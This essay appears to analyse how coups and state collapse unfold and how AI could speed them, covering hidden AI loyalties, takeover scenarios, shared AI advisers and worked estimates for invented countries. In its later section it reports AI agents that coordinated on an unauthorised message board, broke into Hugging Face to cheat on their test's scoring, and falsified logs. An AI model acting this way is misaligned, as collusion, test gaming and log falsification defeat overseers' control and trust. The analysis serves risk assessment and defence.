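The ruler is slightly worse off at first and better off later. In Ghana, officers who resented Kwame Nkrumah's presidential guard overthrew him in February 1966, before he reached the later years. Erica De Bruin treats the case as a warning in *How to Prevent Coups* (2020). Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and survived.

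The type of force may therefore matter, but the statistics only partly match the individual cases. The Strategy Bridge reports that new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt the next year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Yet Nkrumah's new force was a presidential guard. With so few examples of each type, an assessor shouldn't put much weight on the difference.

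De Bruin acknowledges that cause and effect are also hard to separate. Rulers who expect a coup are more likely to create new forces, so the forces may be a result of the danger more than a cause of it. The economist Gutmann, whose own research found little sign that counterbalancing prevents coups, would have liked the results on coup success checked against other measures. The study also leaves out self-coups and concentrates on countries with weaker norms against coups than the United States has. Even so, the statistical evidence for this feature is better than for any other on the checklist.

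### Pay, legitimacy and warning

Unpaid or hungry soldiers have less to lose by leaving, so their thresholds for defection are lower. Afghanistan in 2021 is the clearest recent example, though the evidence comes mostly from interviews after the defeat. Kapp's trouble with the Reichsbank shows that a challenger needs to pay people too. In Ukraine, low army pay before 2022 caused high turnover and left units short of specialists, but the turnover also meant that the country had many civilians with military training when it needed to mobilise. An assessor should ask when soldiers were last paid, who can stop their pay, and how many days of food and ammunition each unit holds.

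Public legitimacy can lead officials and soldiers to expect crowds and strikes, which makes joining the challenger look riskier. In Turkey in 2016, civilians also physically blocked bases. In Kyiv, the authorities reportedly handed out 25,000 rifles, and the Modern War Institute estimates that hundreds of thousands of civilians helped indirectly.

Opinion polls are a poor way to measure in advance whether people will resist. Russian planners had surveys showing that Ukrainians distrusted their leaders and cared mainly about the economy, and concluded that few would resist. But people who dislike their government can dislike an invader more. Popular support also takes time to organise, and arming volunteers creates a further risk because the state may not know afterwards who has the weapons.

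Warning gives a defender time to move people and equipment, but only if someone believes it. Kyiv's police believed the warnings and blocked the runways. Until days before the invasion, Ukrainian intelligence thought the main attack would come in the eastern region of Donbas, partly because intercepted conversations showed that Russian soldiers north of Kyiv, whom nobody had told about the invasion, didn't expect to fight. On the first morning, one of the three battalions assigned to defend Kyiv was still at its base 85 kilometres away, and one of its companies waited hours for weapons because the truck carrying them had broken down.

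In South Korea, the opposition politician Kim Min-seok had warned for months that Yoon might declare martial law. Many people dismissed the idea, but it was at least familiar when the announcement came. Acting on every warning is expensive. Full mobilisation would have damaged Ukraine's economy, and Russia could have postponed its attack until Ukraine could no longer afford to stay ready.

### When one protection weakens another

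An institution can't maximise all nine features at once. Dispersal, for example, protects it from decapitation but makes it harder to command, as Ukraine's air defences show. In the first 48 hours of the war, Russia engaged about 75 percent of the fixed sites but only about 10 percent of the mobile ones. The dispersed systems survived, but many couldn't coordinate for the first 24 hours. Ukraine intercepted about 12 to 18 percent of cruise missiles in the first phase of the war, compared with 40 to 60 percent in the next. The strikes also caused some of the disruption, so dispersal doesn't explain the whole difference.

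Ukraine's Territorial Defence Forces had a similar problem. The government put them under a unified structure only in January 2022. They had willing volunteers but little communication or command, and Zabrodskyi and colleagues judge that in many cases they got in the army's way at first.

Pre-delegation can make the control problem worse, as Iran's strikes on its neighbours may have shown. A standing order does less harm if it is narrow. A commander who loses contact might have authority to defend a base and feed its soldiers, but not to attack another country. That authority could expire as soon as a verified superior restored contact.

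Guarding against coups can also weaken an army against foreign enemies. Powell (2014) argues in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that counterbalancing weakens the military by diverting resources from the regular forces. Rival forces may also be reluctant to share information or train together. Ukraine in 2022 needed cadets, police, special forces and artillery to fight together at short notice, which would have been much harder if the government had spent years encouraging them to distrust one another.

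Which protection should come first depends on the attacker. Dispersal and deep succession help most when outsiders try to remove the leadership, while lawful refusal and a strong parliament help most when the leadership itself is the danger. Counterbalancing is for governments that fear their own army, and other governments may be better off without it.

The features also overlap, so an assessor shouldn't lower an estimate separately for each of nine good answers. Officers who know the law, trust their colleagues and get paid on time may score well on several features for the same reason. In the table, "speed" means a feature changes how long a collapse would take, and "likelihood" means it changes the chance of one. The ratings of the evidence are judgements.

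| Feature | What it affects | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession depth | Likelihood | Weak to moderate | Named heirs can become rivals |
| Pre-delegation | Speed | Weak | Units may act against the government's wishes |
| Independent verification of orders | Both | Weak | Genuine orders arrive later |
| Habits of lawful refusal | Both | Moderate | Staff may refuse lawful orders |
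| Dispersed authority | Both | Moderate | Less control over local bodies |
| Counterbalancing | Both | Moderate, with the best statistics | More coup attempts at first, a weaker army and a risk of civil war |
| Pay and supply | Both | Moderate | Money and storage |
| Public legitimacy | Likelihood | Mixed | Crowds and strikes can also turn on the government |
| Prior warning | Likelihood | Moderate | False alarms and costly mobilisation |

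## Adjusting the estimate for what AI changes

Most of the protections on the checklist depend on people who can refuse, stall or ask questions, like the bank officials who would not pay Kapp in 1920 or the colonel who held up the helicopters in Seoul in 2024. Software in their place would have made the payments and cleared the flights immediately unless someone had designed it to refuse or delay. Evidence from past crises therefore applies less to a government as AI reduces its need for people's consent.

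Most governments in 2026 still need people's cooperation for almost everything that a coup would disrupt. An attacker who uses AI still has to win soldiers over, deceive them or persuade them to stay in barracks, so the record of coups and the threshold models remain the best place to start. They would be much less useful for predicting what happens with an army of machines, which no state has yet built.

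### Three ways to need fewer people

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes how AI could remove the need for that consent. It considers future AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and identifies three risk factors.

A leader could have an AI workforce that openly obeys only that leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. The robots will therefore carry out some illegal orders from the head of state, even though nobody meant to build an army for a coup.

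AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to work for one side while serving another. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is best placed to arrange this, because they could order the company's AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass it on, until a version was used in military equipment. An army might inspect what it bought very carefully and still miss a change made several generations earlier. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, developers could already train models to deceive their users, but the deception was crude, and hiding it in a prominent model without colleagues noticing would have been very difficult.

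Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Rising training costs limit how many companies can compete, and companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI can do the research, a company may no longer need the human researchers who would have noticed misuse. A small group in that position could hack an army's machines or secretly build its own weapons.

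| Risk factor | Whose consent the attacker no longer needs | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforce loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officials who carry out orders | The institution gives their jobs to AI |
| Hidden loyalties | The same people, and the superiors who think they control the AI | The institution gives their jobs to AI, and inspectors miss the loyalty |
| Exclusive access | Hackers, strategists and weapons builders | One group gets far ahead and keeps its best AI to itself |

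These factors make one another worse. An executive whose AI staff never object can order them to plant a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and outsiders are less likely to find it if they have only weaker AI. That system could then give the executive's opponents bad advice. Forethought points out that the same argument applies to an AI takeover, in which the AI seizes power for itself instead of for a small group.

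A plotter who needs fewer people is less likely to be refused or reported. Suppose each person the plotter approaches has a 90 percent chance of agreeing to help and keeping quiet. The chance that everyone does so is about 12 percent if the plotter needs 20 people, 59 percent for five, and 90 percent for one. Real recruits influence one another, so the true difference may be smaller, but each additional recruit is still another person who might go to the police.

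### Losing the brake

Forethought regards people's unwillingness to carry out illegal or immoral orders as one of history's main checks on power. Such refusals helped defeat the plotters in Germany in 1920, the Soviet Union in 1991 and South Korea in 2024. All three attempts would have had a much better chance of succeeding if obedient machines had done the work of the soldiers and officials.

People can also doubt a machine. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a warning that five American missiles were on their way. He judged it a false alarm, because a real attack would have used far more. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asks in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez what an AI would have done in Petrov's place. Nobody knows, and Petrov himself was relying on a hunch. But in an institution with thousands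 of people, any one of them might stop to ask whether an order makes sense. If the institution replaces them with copies of one model, the copies may all respond to the order in the same way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case about whole societies. It argues that states have served human interests reliably only because they needed people's participation to thrive, and that this incentive will weaken as AI replaces people. On this account, people could lose control this way without a coup.

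Rulers have good reason to want to depend less on human subordinates. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, explains that a general who is good at winning wars is also good at staging coups, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. AI could help them watch their subordinates more closely or replace them, but Gunitsky is sceptical. The essay opens with a Stanisław Lem story about a king who merges himself with his whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and whose dreams then start plotting against him. A real ruler who replaced the palace guards with machines would have to fear anyone who could change the machines' software, instead of fearing the guards.

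Automation can also protect a lawful government. A colonel can't persuade robot soldiers to join a coup if they accept only lawful orders, and they won't delay taking a side until the outcome is clear. An assessor therefore needs to know who can command the machines as well as how many there are. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, add that AI gives authoritarian leaders speed and scale but also helps activists organise and expose corruption.

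This matters even if an army is only partly automated. A ruler with a modest force of obedient machines could succeed the way Jerry Rawlings did in Ghana, if the human soldiers were unsure enough to stand aside.

### How automated armed forces are now

Armies are still a long way from this. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by a former army aviation officer, finds that American military AI consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

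Drones are the most likely exception, but they still need people. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of uncrewed vehicles and aircraft a year, and every one needs at least one pilot. If the radio link fails, a $300 AI module on some Ukrainian drones can keep them heading for a target the pilot has already chosen. Steckler cites an estimate that AI navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. But these drones add nothing to the automated share, because a person still has to launch them and pick the target.

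The Pentagon has also been slow to buy autonomous weapons. Its Replicator programme, launched in 2023 to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Steckler observes that the US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test. But the military can move faster in wartime. A small company won a contract in the summer of 2025 to build a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later.

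In militaries, AI software is spreading faster than robots. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue is the use of AI in more kinds of military work, rather than autonomy itself. The spread of software makes the automated share harder to judge, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation may have stopped checking it. Researchers call this automation bias, and Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that military AI may encourage it. An assessor could test for it by slipping a few bad recommendations into an exercise and counting how many the officers reject.

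The US armed forces have probably automated almost none of the work that a coup depends on, such as guarding buildings, arresting ministers and blocking roads. They may well have automated more of their administrative work, but that share is harder to measure.

### Will armies come to depend on AI?

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects competition to push automation much further. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The argument has four steps:

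1. Attackers will use AI in ways that people can't stop unaided, such as finding huge numbers of software flaws or sending intelligent drones after anyone they choose.
2. Defenders will therefore need AI too, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars.
3. Every country's military will eventually depend wholly on AI to protect it from the others.
4. If AI starts to speed up AI research enormously, a company that is a few months ahead could soon have AI that no other system can defend against. Police and armies would then have to rely on that one company.

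If the AI was loyal to the company's chief executive, the executive might then control the state's defences in practice. Or the company could sell nothing and use its AI to develop its own weapons. Cotra also worries about AI systems that acquire harmful goals in training. If such systems ran rival armies, they might cooperate against both governments.

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) replies to a later post in which Cotra builds on this argument. Steckler considers three ways an AI could gain military power: taking over existing weapons, building its own, or getting leaders to order their forces not to fight.

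Existing weapons would be very hard for an AI to take over. The United States has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and most of its equipment is under guard, needs a crew and has no internet connection. Steckler, who was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons as a company commander, believes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. An AI could take over the US military only after people had replaced much of this equipment, which tends to happen slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

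Steckler accepts that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks a takeover is improbable because many unlikely things would all have to happen. This is a good argument if the steps are independent. If five independent steps each have a 50 percent chance, all five happen about 3 percent of the time.

But a single cause could make all of them more likely. Suppose there is a one in four chance of a major war or a frantic arms race, in which each step has an 80 percent chance, and that otherwise each step has a 40 percent chance. The average chance of each step is still 50 percent, but the chance of all five is now about 9 percent:

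0.25 × 0.8⁵ + 0.75 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.09

Steckler's paper for Carnegie concludes that total war with an equal such as China would lower most barriers to military AI, although factories would still need time to expand and armies would struggle to make the new systems work together.

The closest thing to a published answer to Steckler is AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, though it responds to a different article. It rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly because people are worried about safety. That only partly answers Steckler, because the obstacles Steckler describes are mostly budgets, habits, factories and paperwork. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* starts from the opposite worry, that decades of digitisation for speed have already made the country less resilient. A tank that works offline still needs fuel and spare parts, which the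 army may order through a network.

Much of the dispute is about timing. Cotra writes about what will happen "eventually", while Steckler writes mainly about how far armies are from that point now. Steckler is almost certainly right about American equipment for the next year or two. After that, the answer depends on how quickly armies would replace crewed equipment under severe pressure, and the evidence on that is mixed.

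The estimate also depends on how large a force an attacker needs. Two million troops are a formidable obstacle only if they resist, and in many coups most of the army did nothing. American soldiers might stand aside for a president whose orders looked lawful, but they would have little reason to do so for a rogue AI. Steckler's argument is therefore much stronger against a rogue AI, the only case the essay covers, than against an insider who uses AI.

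An AI wouldn't need any of the army's equipment to get leaders to order a stand-down, but it would need a threat that the leaders believed, as the United States had in Venezuela.

### What the forecasts mean

People who estimate these dangers are often answering different questions. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from Forethought's newsletter, gives about a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

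Presidents, prime ministers and dictators account for most of the 23 percent. In the two likeliest scenarios, either an authoritarian state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals in AI, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI developer. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to about 8 percent. The figure is lower because a company would have to overcome its own government, which could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. This reasoning is close to Steckler's view that armies are hard to overcome.

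The 23 percent depends on two assumptions, so anyone who doubts them should lower it. If there were a 50 percent chance that both hold, the case in which they do would add about 11 or 12 percentage points to the overall risk. The ranges are also wide, and nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were also gut estimates.

These estimates can help an assessor decide which attackers to worry about, and they suggest worrying most about people who already hold office. None of the estimates is a forecast of a government falling within days. An autocracy could overtake its rivals over many years without any government collapsing, and a head of government who gradually escapes all limits on their power might never need to break the chain of command.

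Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports a more alarming estimate from the researcher Paul Christiano. His estimate doesn't contradict the 8 percent for company leaders, because nonplus assumes that AI does what its controllers want, and people who fear an AI takeover mostly fear that it won't. But it is very hard to reconcile with Steckler's essay. To take over within a year, an AI would have to get round two million troops and their offline equipment, and 10 percent seems much too high for that. The estimate would be easier to defend if the takeover happened mainly inside AI companies and computer networks, and armies lost control only later.

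Some academics doubt AI takeover scenarios in general. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* is scathing about claims that advanced AI could "overthrow the U.S. government", and treats them as speculation. The claims are speculative, but it is also speculative to be confident that AI could never do this.

### Faster planning

AI can already help an attacker who faces a fully human army, and of the ways it helps, faster planning has the most data. In the Carnegie paper, Steckler quotes an official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets the Pentagon could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding the AI model Claude raised it to 5,000.

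American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. That is less than a tenth of the 5,000 a day they could supposedly process, so something other than planning limited them, probably the supply of aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues more generally that the uncertainty of war has tended to frustrate ambitious attempts to automate it.

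Faster planning favours the attacker slightly. Plotters have usually had enough time to plan, but every extra week gives someone another chance to betray them. AI could shorten the planning and replace some of the staff officers they would otherwise have to trust. Once the attack begins, the defender gains at least as much from AI, because it can help a loyal headquarters work out what is happening. AI does much less to speed up the slow parts of a response, such as getting frightened people to make decisions and moving vehicles out of their bases.

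### Forged and impersonated orders

Cloned voices help the attacker where officers accept orders by voice or video alone, but much less where officers can check those orders another way.

AI can also help check whether an order is genuine by comparing it with the sender's location, earlier orders and usual wording. But forgeries are rare on ordinary days, which makes such a system less useful. Suppose it flags 95 percent of forged orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. If one order in 10,000 is forged, about 99 percent of its warnings will be false alarms, and staff will learn to ignore them. If half of all orders were forged during a coup, about 99 percent of the warnings would be correct, but staff might already be ignoring them.

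An institution can reduce this problem by using the system only for a short list of dangerous orders, such as moving troops into the capital or arresting officials. Genuine orders of that kind are so rare that staff have time to phone back about every one.

### Many agents acting together

The argument for rapid takeover depends on an attacker being able to disable many key nodes at once. Human plotters find this hard because every extra target needs more people. AI agents may not have that problem, and an incident in July 2026 showed that large numbers of them can cooperate without anyone telling them to.

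OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised. About 700 of these took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. During the attack, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the board quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

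In threshold terms, nearly all the agents had very low thresholds and the rounds were short. The agents also divided up work, and some accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks so they could gather information for the others. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the incident "a major warning shot". That seems fair, because agents that organise themselves like this could be very useful to an attacker.

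The agents sometimes came into conflict over shared tools, though. The attack also faded after many of their runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that the investigators identified. This suggests that a swarm of agents can have key nodes of its own, but the investigators also attribute the decline to a lack of useful results, so it's unclear how much losing the coordinators mattered.

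The Hugging Face incident is good evidence about disabling many systems at once, but almost no evidence about whether people would start obeying an attacker. The agents broke into computers, which didn't require persuading anyone to change sides, and nobody at Hugging Face had to start taking orders from them, so the incident doesn't show that a government would fall. If agents did the same to a ministry, they might shut down its network or steal its files, but its staff could go on obeying the minister.

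On balance, being able to act in many places at once favours the attacker, particularly in the first hours. Defenders can use AI to find and fix weaknesses, which Forethought recommends doing before armies deploy AI widely. AI can also watch for intruders, but it needs trustworthy records. The agents at OpenAI looked for ways to falsify the logs of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators checked contained small falsifications. A defender should therefore keep a copy of the logs where the agents can't change it.

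### Sharing the same AI

If many offices use one AI system, whoever controls that system can reach all of them. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) notes that the Pentagon's AI relies on publicly released models, which adversaries can study without breaking into anything. *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that NATO's version of the Maven system became fully operational in August 2026. Allies have good reasons to share such a system, but they would all be exposed to its faults.

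Forethought describes a scenario in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser, and it tells all these officers at the same time that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded.

Sending officers a false message through a shared AI adviser could work better than phoning twenty colonels one by one. Each officer would know that the others had probably received the same message, so it would create common knowledge almost as well as a broadcast. But officers would have to trust the adviser about politics as well as tactics. The trick might also fail if they turned on the television and saw the president alive and free, as Turkish officers did in 2016.

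A shared system favours whoever controls it, whether the lawful government, a supplier or an intruder. Shared systems are probably the most worrying of these changes for a defender, because one intrusion could deceive many people and disable many systems at once.

Faster planning, forged orders, many agents and shared systems are reasons to widen the estimate's range more than to raise the best guess, as long as soldiers and officials are still human. An assessor might add up to 5 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success against a well-prepared state, and up to 10 where officers have no independent way to check orders. These figures are judgements, since nobody has yet tried an AI-enabled coup that could test them.

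### Safeguards that could slow an attack

The most direct way to restore the brake is to build military AI that follows the law and refuses to take part in a coup. Forethought recommends this but accepts that it would be difficult. An AI may not know whose interpretation to follow when a president and a court disagree about what is legal, and officers may not want a weapon that disputes their orders in a war.

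Specific rules would help. A machine could apply South Korea's rule on lifting martial law much more easily than it could decide whether an order is undemocratic. It would still need a reliable way to find out that parliament had voted, because a coup plotter could try to cut it off from the news.

Forethought also proposes that no one person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Several senior officials would have to approve important orders, and a judge could possibly veto them. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* suggests a similar rule for extreme actions. Requiring more approvals would slow down an attacker, but it could also slow down the defence against a surprise invasion. An army could limit that delay by requiring the extra approvals only for operations inside its own country.

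Buying AI from several independent suppliers would make it harder to compromise a whole army at once. If three companies each supplied a third of the army's machines, a hidden loyalty in one company's AI would leave the other two-thirds able to resist. But a third of an army could be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing, and the suppliers might all have built on the same underlying model. Cotra also points out that keeping several companies level would tighten the race between them and leave less time to make AI safe.

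Wider access to the best AI would help defenders respond faster. Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use themselves. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, supports giving several branches of government access to the best systems. A parliament with AI as good as the president's would have a better chance of spotting a power grab before it was over. But if companies sold these models to everyone, attackers could buy them too, and 80,000 Hours warns that spreading powerful AI widely carries risks.

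A leader who wants to seize power might try to remove these safeguards first. Forethought still thinks they are worthwhile, partly because a leader can't change some of them alone, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company. The attempt to remove them could also warn parliament, the courts and the army, giving them more time to respond than a surprise attack would.

Most of these measures need checking by someone outside the company or the army, and such checks are still largely missing. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. An assessor should therefore lower an estimate only for safeguards that independent inspectors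 have tested, not for company promises.

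## A worked estimate for three kinds of state

Arland, Brenia and Corvia are invented countries, each with security forces equal in strength to 100,000 soldiers and police. They face different attackers, so the same method gives them very different estimates.

| | Arland | Brenia | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A foreign state that uses AI to find targets | Colonels who use AI to forge messages | The official who controls the security robots |
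| Who does the coercive work | People | People | People, plus machines that make up 20 percent of the force |
| Main protection | Three named successors for each key post | Independent television | A parliament that can cancel emergency orders |
| Main weakness | Radios that depend on three days of generator fuel | Officers who accept orders by video call | One person can command every machine |

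The end point for all three kinds of state is that most of the force stops acting on lawful orders for at least seven days. Each estimate covers the 30 days after the first overt act.

### Arland, struck from outside

Foreign missiles kill Arland's president and several ministers in one night. No foreign troops arrive, and no rival in Arland claims the presidency. The record of coups doesn't help because nobody inside the state is trying to take it over. The assessor therefore starts from the effect of losing a leader, which adds 1 to 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse. The 10-point figure comes from research that followed armed groups for two years, so the assessor can use it for a month as well as a week.

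Arland's named successors don't lower this range, because it is already based on clear rules of succession. But if the strikes also cut the power for longer than three days, the fuel will run out and the radios will fail, which might raise the top of the range by 2 points.

AI lets the attacker hit more people and systems on the first night. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using the Pentagon's targeting software matched a unit from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. An exercise is easier than a war, and the 20 people still needed aircraft supplied by others. But a smaller country might now be able to plan simultaneous strikes on all three successors to a post, which could add another 3 points at the top.

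The attacker's AI can be a key node too. When Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over contract terms in 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model in the Pentagon's system. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, admitting that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch to another.

Arland's chance of collapse is therefore about 1 to 15 percent, with a best guess of 4 percent. If it does collapse, that will probably take three days to a month. Soldiers have nobody to defect to, so most of those who stop obeying would go home, and they would have little reason to leave until the radios fail on the third day or a monthly payday passes without pay. A collapse within hours would require most of the force to walk away before anyone had gone hungry or unpaid.

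Arland's new president might also obey the attacker while the army continues to obey the president. Venezuela's successor made concessions on oil in 2026, while Iran's conceded very little. With only those two cases as evidence, a reasonable range for the probability of this outcome is 10 to 50 percent.

### Brenia, attacked by its own colonels

Six colonels occupy Brenia's defence ministry at 5 a.m. Every garrison commander then gets a video call in which a deepfake of the chief of staff announces that the whole army has joined the colonels.

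The estimate starts from the 29 percent success rate of coups by officers outside the political elite, with a range of 20 to 40 percent. The much higher rate for generals doesn't apply to colonels who only fake a general's involvement. The 29 percent figure may change because it draws on Powell and Thyne's list of coups, and they announced in August 2026 that updates would lead to "substantial revisions".

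Brenia's independent television could show the president alive, as CNN Turk did in 2016, which might take 5 points off the bottom of the range. But Brenia's officers have no independent way to check a video call, so the assessor raises the estimate by as much as 10 points for AI. The resulting range is 15 to 50 percent, with a best guess of 35.

The speed depends on how quickly officers believe the call and act on it. The killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011 gives a rough idea of how fast people believe startling news. Keith Urbahn, a former chief of staff to Donald Rumsfeld, tweeted that bin Laden was dead before any official announcement. Poynter (2012) reports that when news outlets confirmed the story about 20 minutes later, 80 percent of the Twitter users discussing bin Laden were already certain of his death. They trusted Urbahn because of his former job, and plotters would impersonate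 a chief of staff for the same reason.

Twitter users risked nothing by believing Urbahn, though, and people who weren't online that evening took longer to find out. In a survey of 324 students at an American university, 80 percent took up to a few hours to hear the news. A round of defection might therefore last 20 minutes if officers are as quick as the Twitter users, or three hours if they are as slow as the students and have to get vehicles moving.

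If the army collapses, it could do so in as little as two hours, the time six fast rounds would take. At the slow end, it would take four days, the longest that the overt phase of a coup with a clear result usually lasts. The collapse would most likely come within the first day, because the forgery becomes less convincing with every hour that the real chief of staff is free to contradict it. Brenia could remove most of the added risk by requiring commanders to phone back before moving troops.

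### Corvia, where machines make up a fifth of the force

Corvia's security robots guard buildings, block roads and make arrests. The official who controls them orders them to detain the prime minister.

Corvia's robots do whatever the controller tells them, all at the same moment. Human forces can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues add that they can also overthrow a government that treats them too badly.

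The threshold model needs only a small change to include them. Let *a* be the automated share, and let *s*(*t*) be the share of the whole force that has defected after round *t*, counting both machines and people:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *F*[*s*(*t*)], starting from *s*(0) = *a*

*F*[*s*] is the proportion of humans whose threshold is *s* or less. Suppose these thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The typical soldier then defects only after half the force has defected.

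With an automated share of 20 percent, the calculation goes like this:

1. The machines defect together, so 20 percent of the force has gone before any human decides.
2. About 6.7 percent of the humans have a threshold of 20 percent or less. They are 5.3 percent of the whole force, so the total rises to 25.3 percent.
3. Now 10.9 percent of the humans have a low enough threshold, and the total reaches 28.7 percent.
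4. The total passes half in the eighth round and 99 percent in the twelfth.

| Automated share | Final share defecting | Rounds to pass half | With 20-minute rounds | With 3-hour rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 13% | Never | – | – |
| 15% | About 22% | Never | – | – |
| 18% | Over 99% | 16 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 48 hours |
| 20% | Over 99% | 8 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 24 hours |
| 30% | Over 99% | 2 | 40 minutes | 6 hours |

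The tipping point is near 17 percent. Just above it, the cascade runs slowly, so a government could lose its army over two days with little visible change from one hour to the next. If machines made up more than half the force, the state would meet the definition of collapse as soon as they switched sides, however loyal the humans were.

A share below the tipping point isn't necessarily safe, since the controller might still take power with 10 percent of the force if the human soldiers stood aside.

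In the model, an off switch that the controller can't block can also stop the cascade if the government uses it early enough. Suppose Corvia's government shuts the machines down, and soldiers stop counting them. The cascade then continues only if more than half of the humans have already defected. With an automated share of 20 percent, 42 percent of the humans have defected after eight rounds and 57 percent after nine. The government therefore has until the end of the eighth round to use the switch. That gives it 2 hours 40 minutes or a full day, depending on how fast people learn what others have done.

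### How fragile the tipping point is

Nobody knows the thresholds of a real army, and fairly small changes in them shift the tipping point a lot. The table gives the automated share at which a cascade would spread to most of the humans.

| Mean human threshold | Standard deviation 15 | Standard deviation 20 | Standard deviation 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 12% | 5% | No machines needed |
| 50% | 23% | 17% | 11% |
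| 60% | 35% | 29% | 24% |

Corvia's 20 percent is above the tipping point in five of these nine cases. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast for any real state.

Two curves with the same mean and standard deviation can have different tipping points. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) study the same equation in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, with committed activists in place of the machines. They use a different symmetric curve, with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of about 22, and their tipping point is one in nine, or 11 percent. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation tips at 14 percent.

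Chance matters too when few people are deciding. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that for this kind of sudden collapse, the range where either outcome is possible shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of people. For Corvia, the range extends roughly 4 percentage points on either side of the tipping point if 100 commanders decide for everyone, and 0.4 points if 10,000 people decide for themselves.

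The estimate also assumes that a soldier reacts to a robot's defection as strongly as to a colleague's. Granovetter allowed for unequal influence by giving a friend twice the weight of a stranger. If Corvia's soldiers give each robot half the weight of a person, the tipping point rises from 17 to 29 percent. If they give it twice the weight, perhaps because it is better armed, the tipping point falls to 9 percent.

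Where the robots are placed probably matters too. *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators* (2013) simulated cascades in which people respond only to those they are connected to, and found that a cascade spread furthest and fastest when it began with the best-connected people. Robots at the defence ministry's gate, where every officer passes them, might therefore have more effect than the same number on a remote border.

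The gap in the results between 22 percent and 99 percent is also suspicious. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) criticises models with bell-curve thresholds for usually predicting, unrealistically, that either nobody or everybody will act. In its own model, people watch their neighbours instead of the whole population, and a cascade can stop partway. A real army might well split, with some regions lost and others loyal, and an assessor should allow for that.

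### Corvia's estimate

The controller holds high office, as elite officers do, but has never commanded troops. The starting range therefore runs from 29 percent, the success rate of ordinary officers, to 76 percent, the rate for elite officers. Parliament can cancel the controller's orders, but that lowers the estimate only if its vote reaches the machines or someone who can switch them off, and nobody in Corvia has arranged for that.

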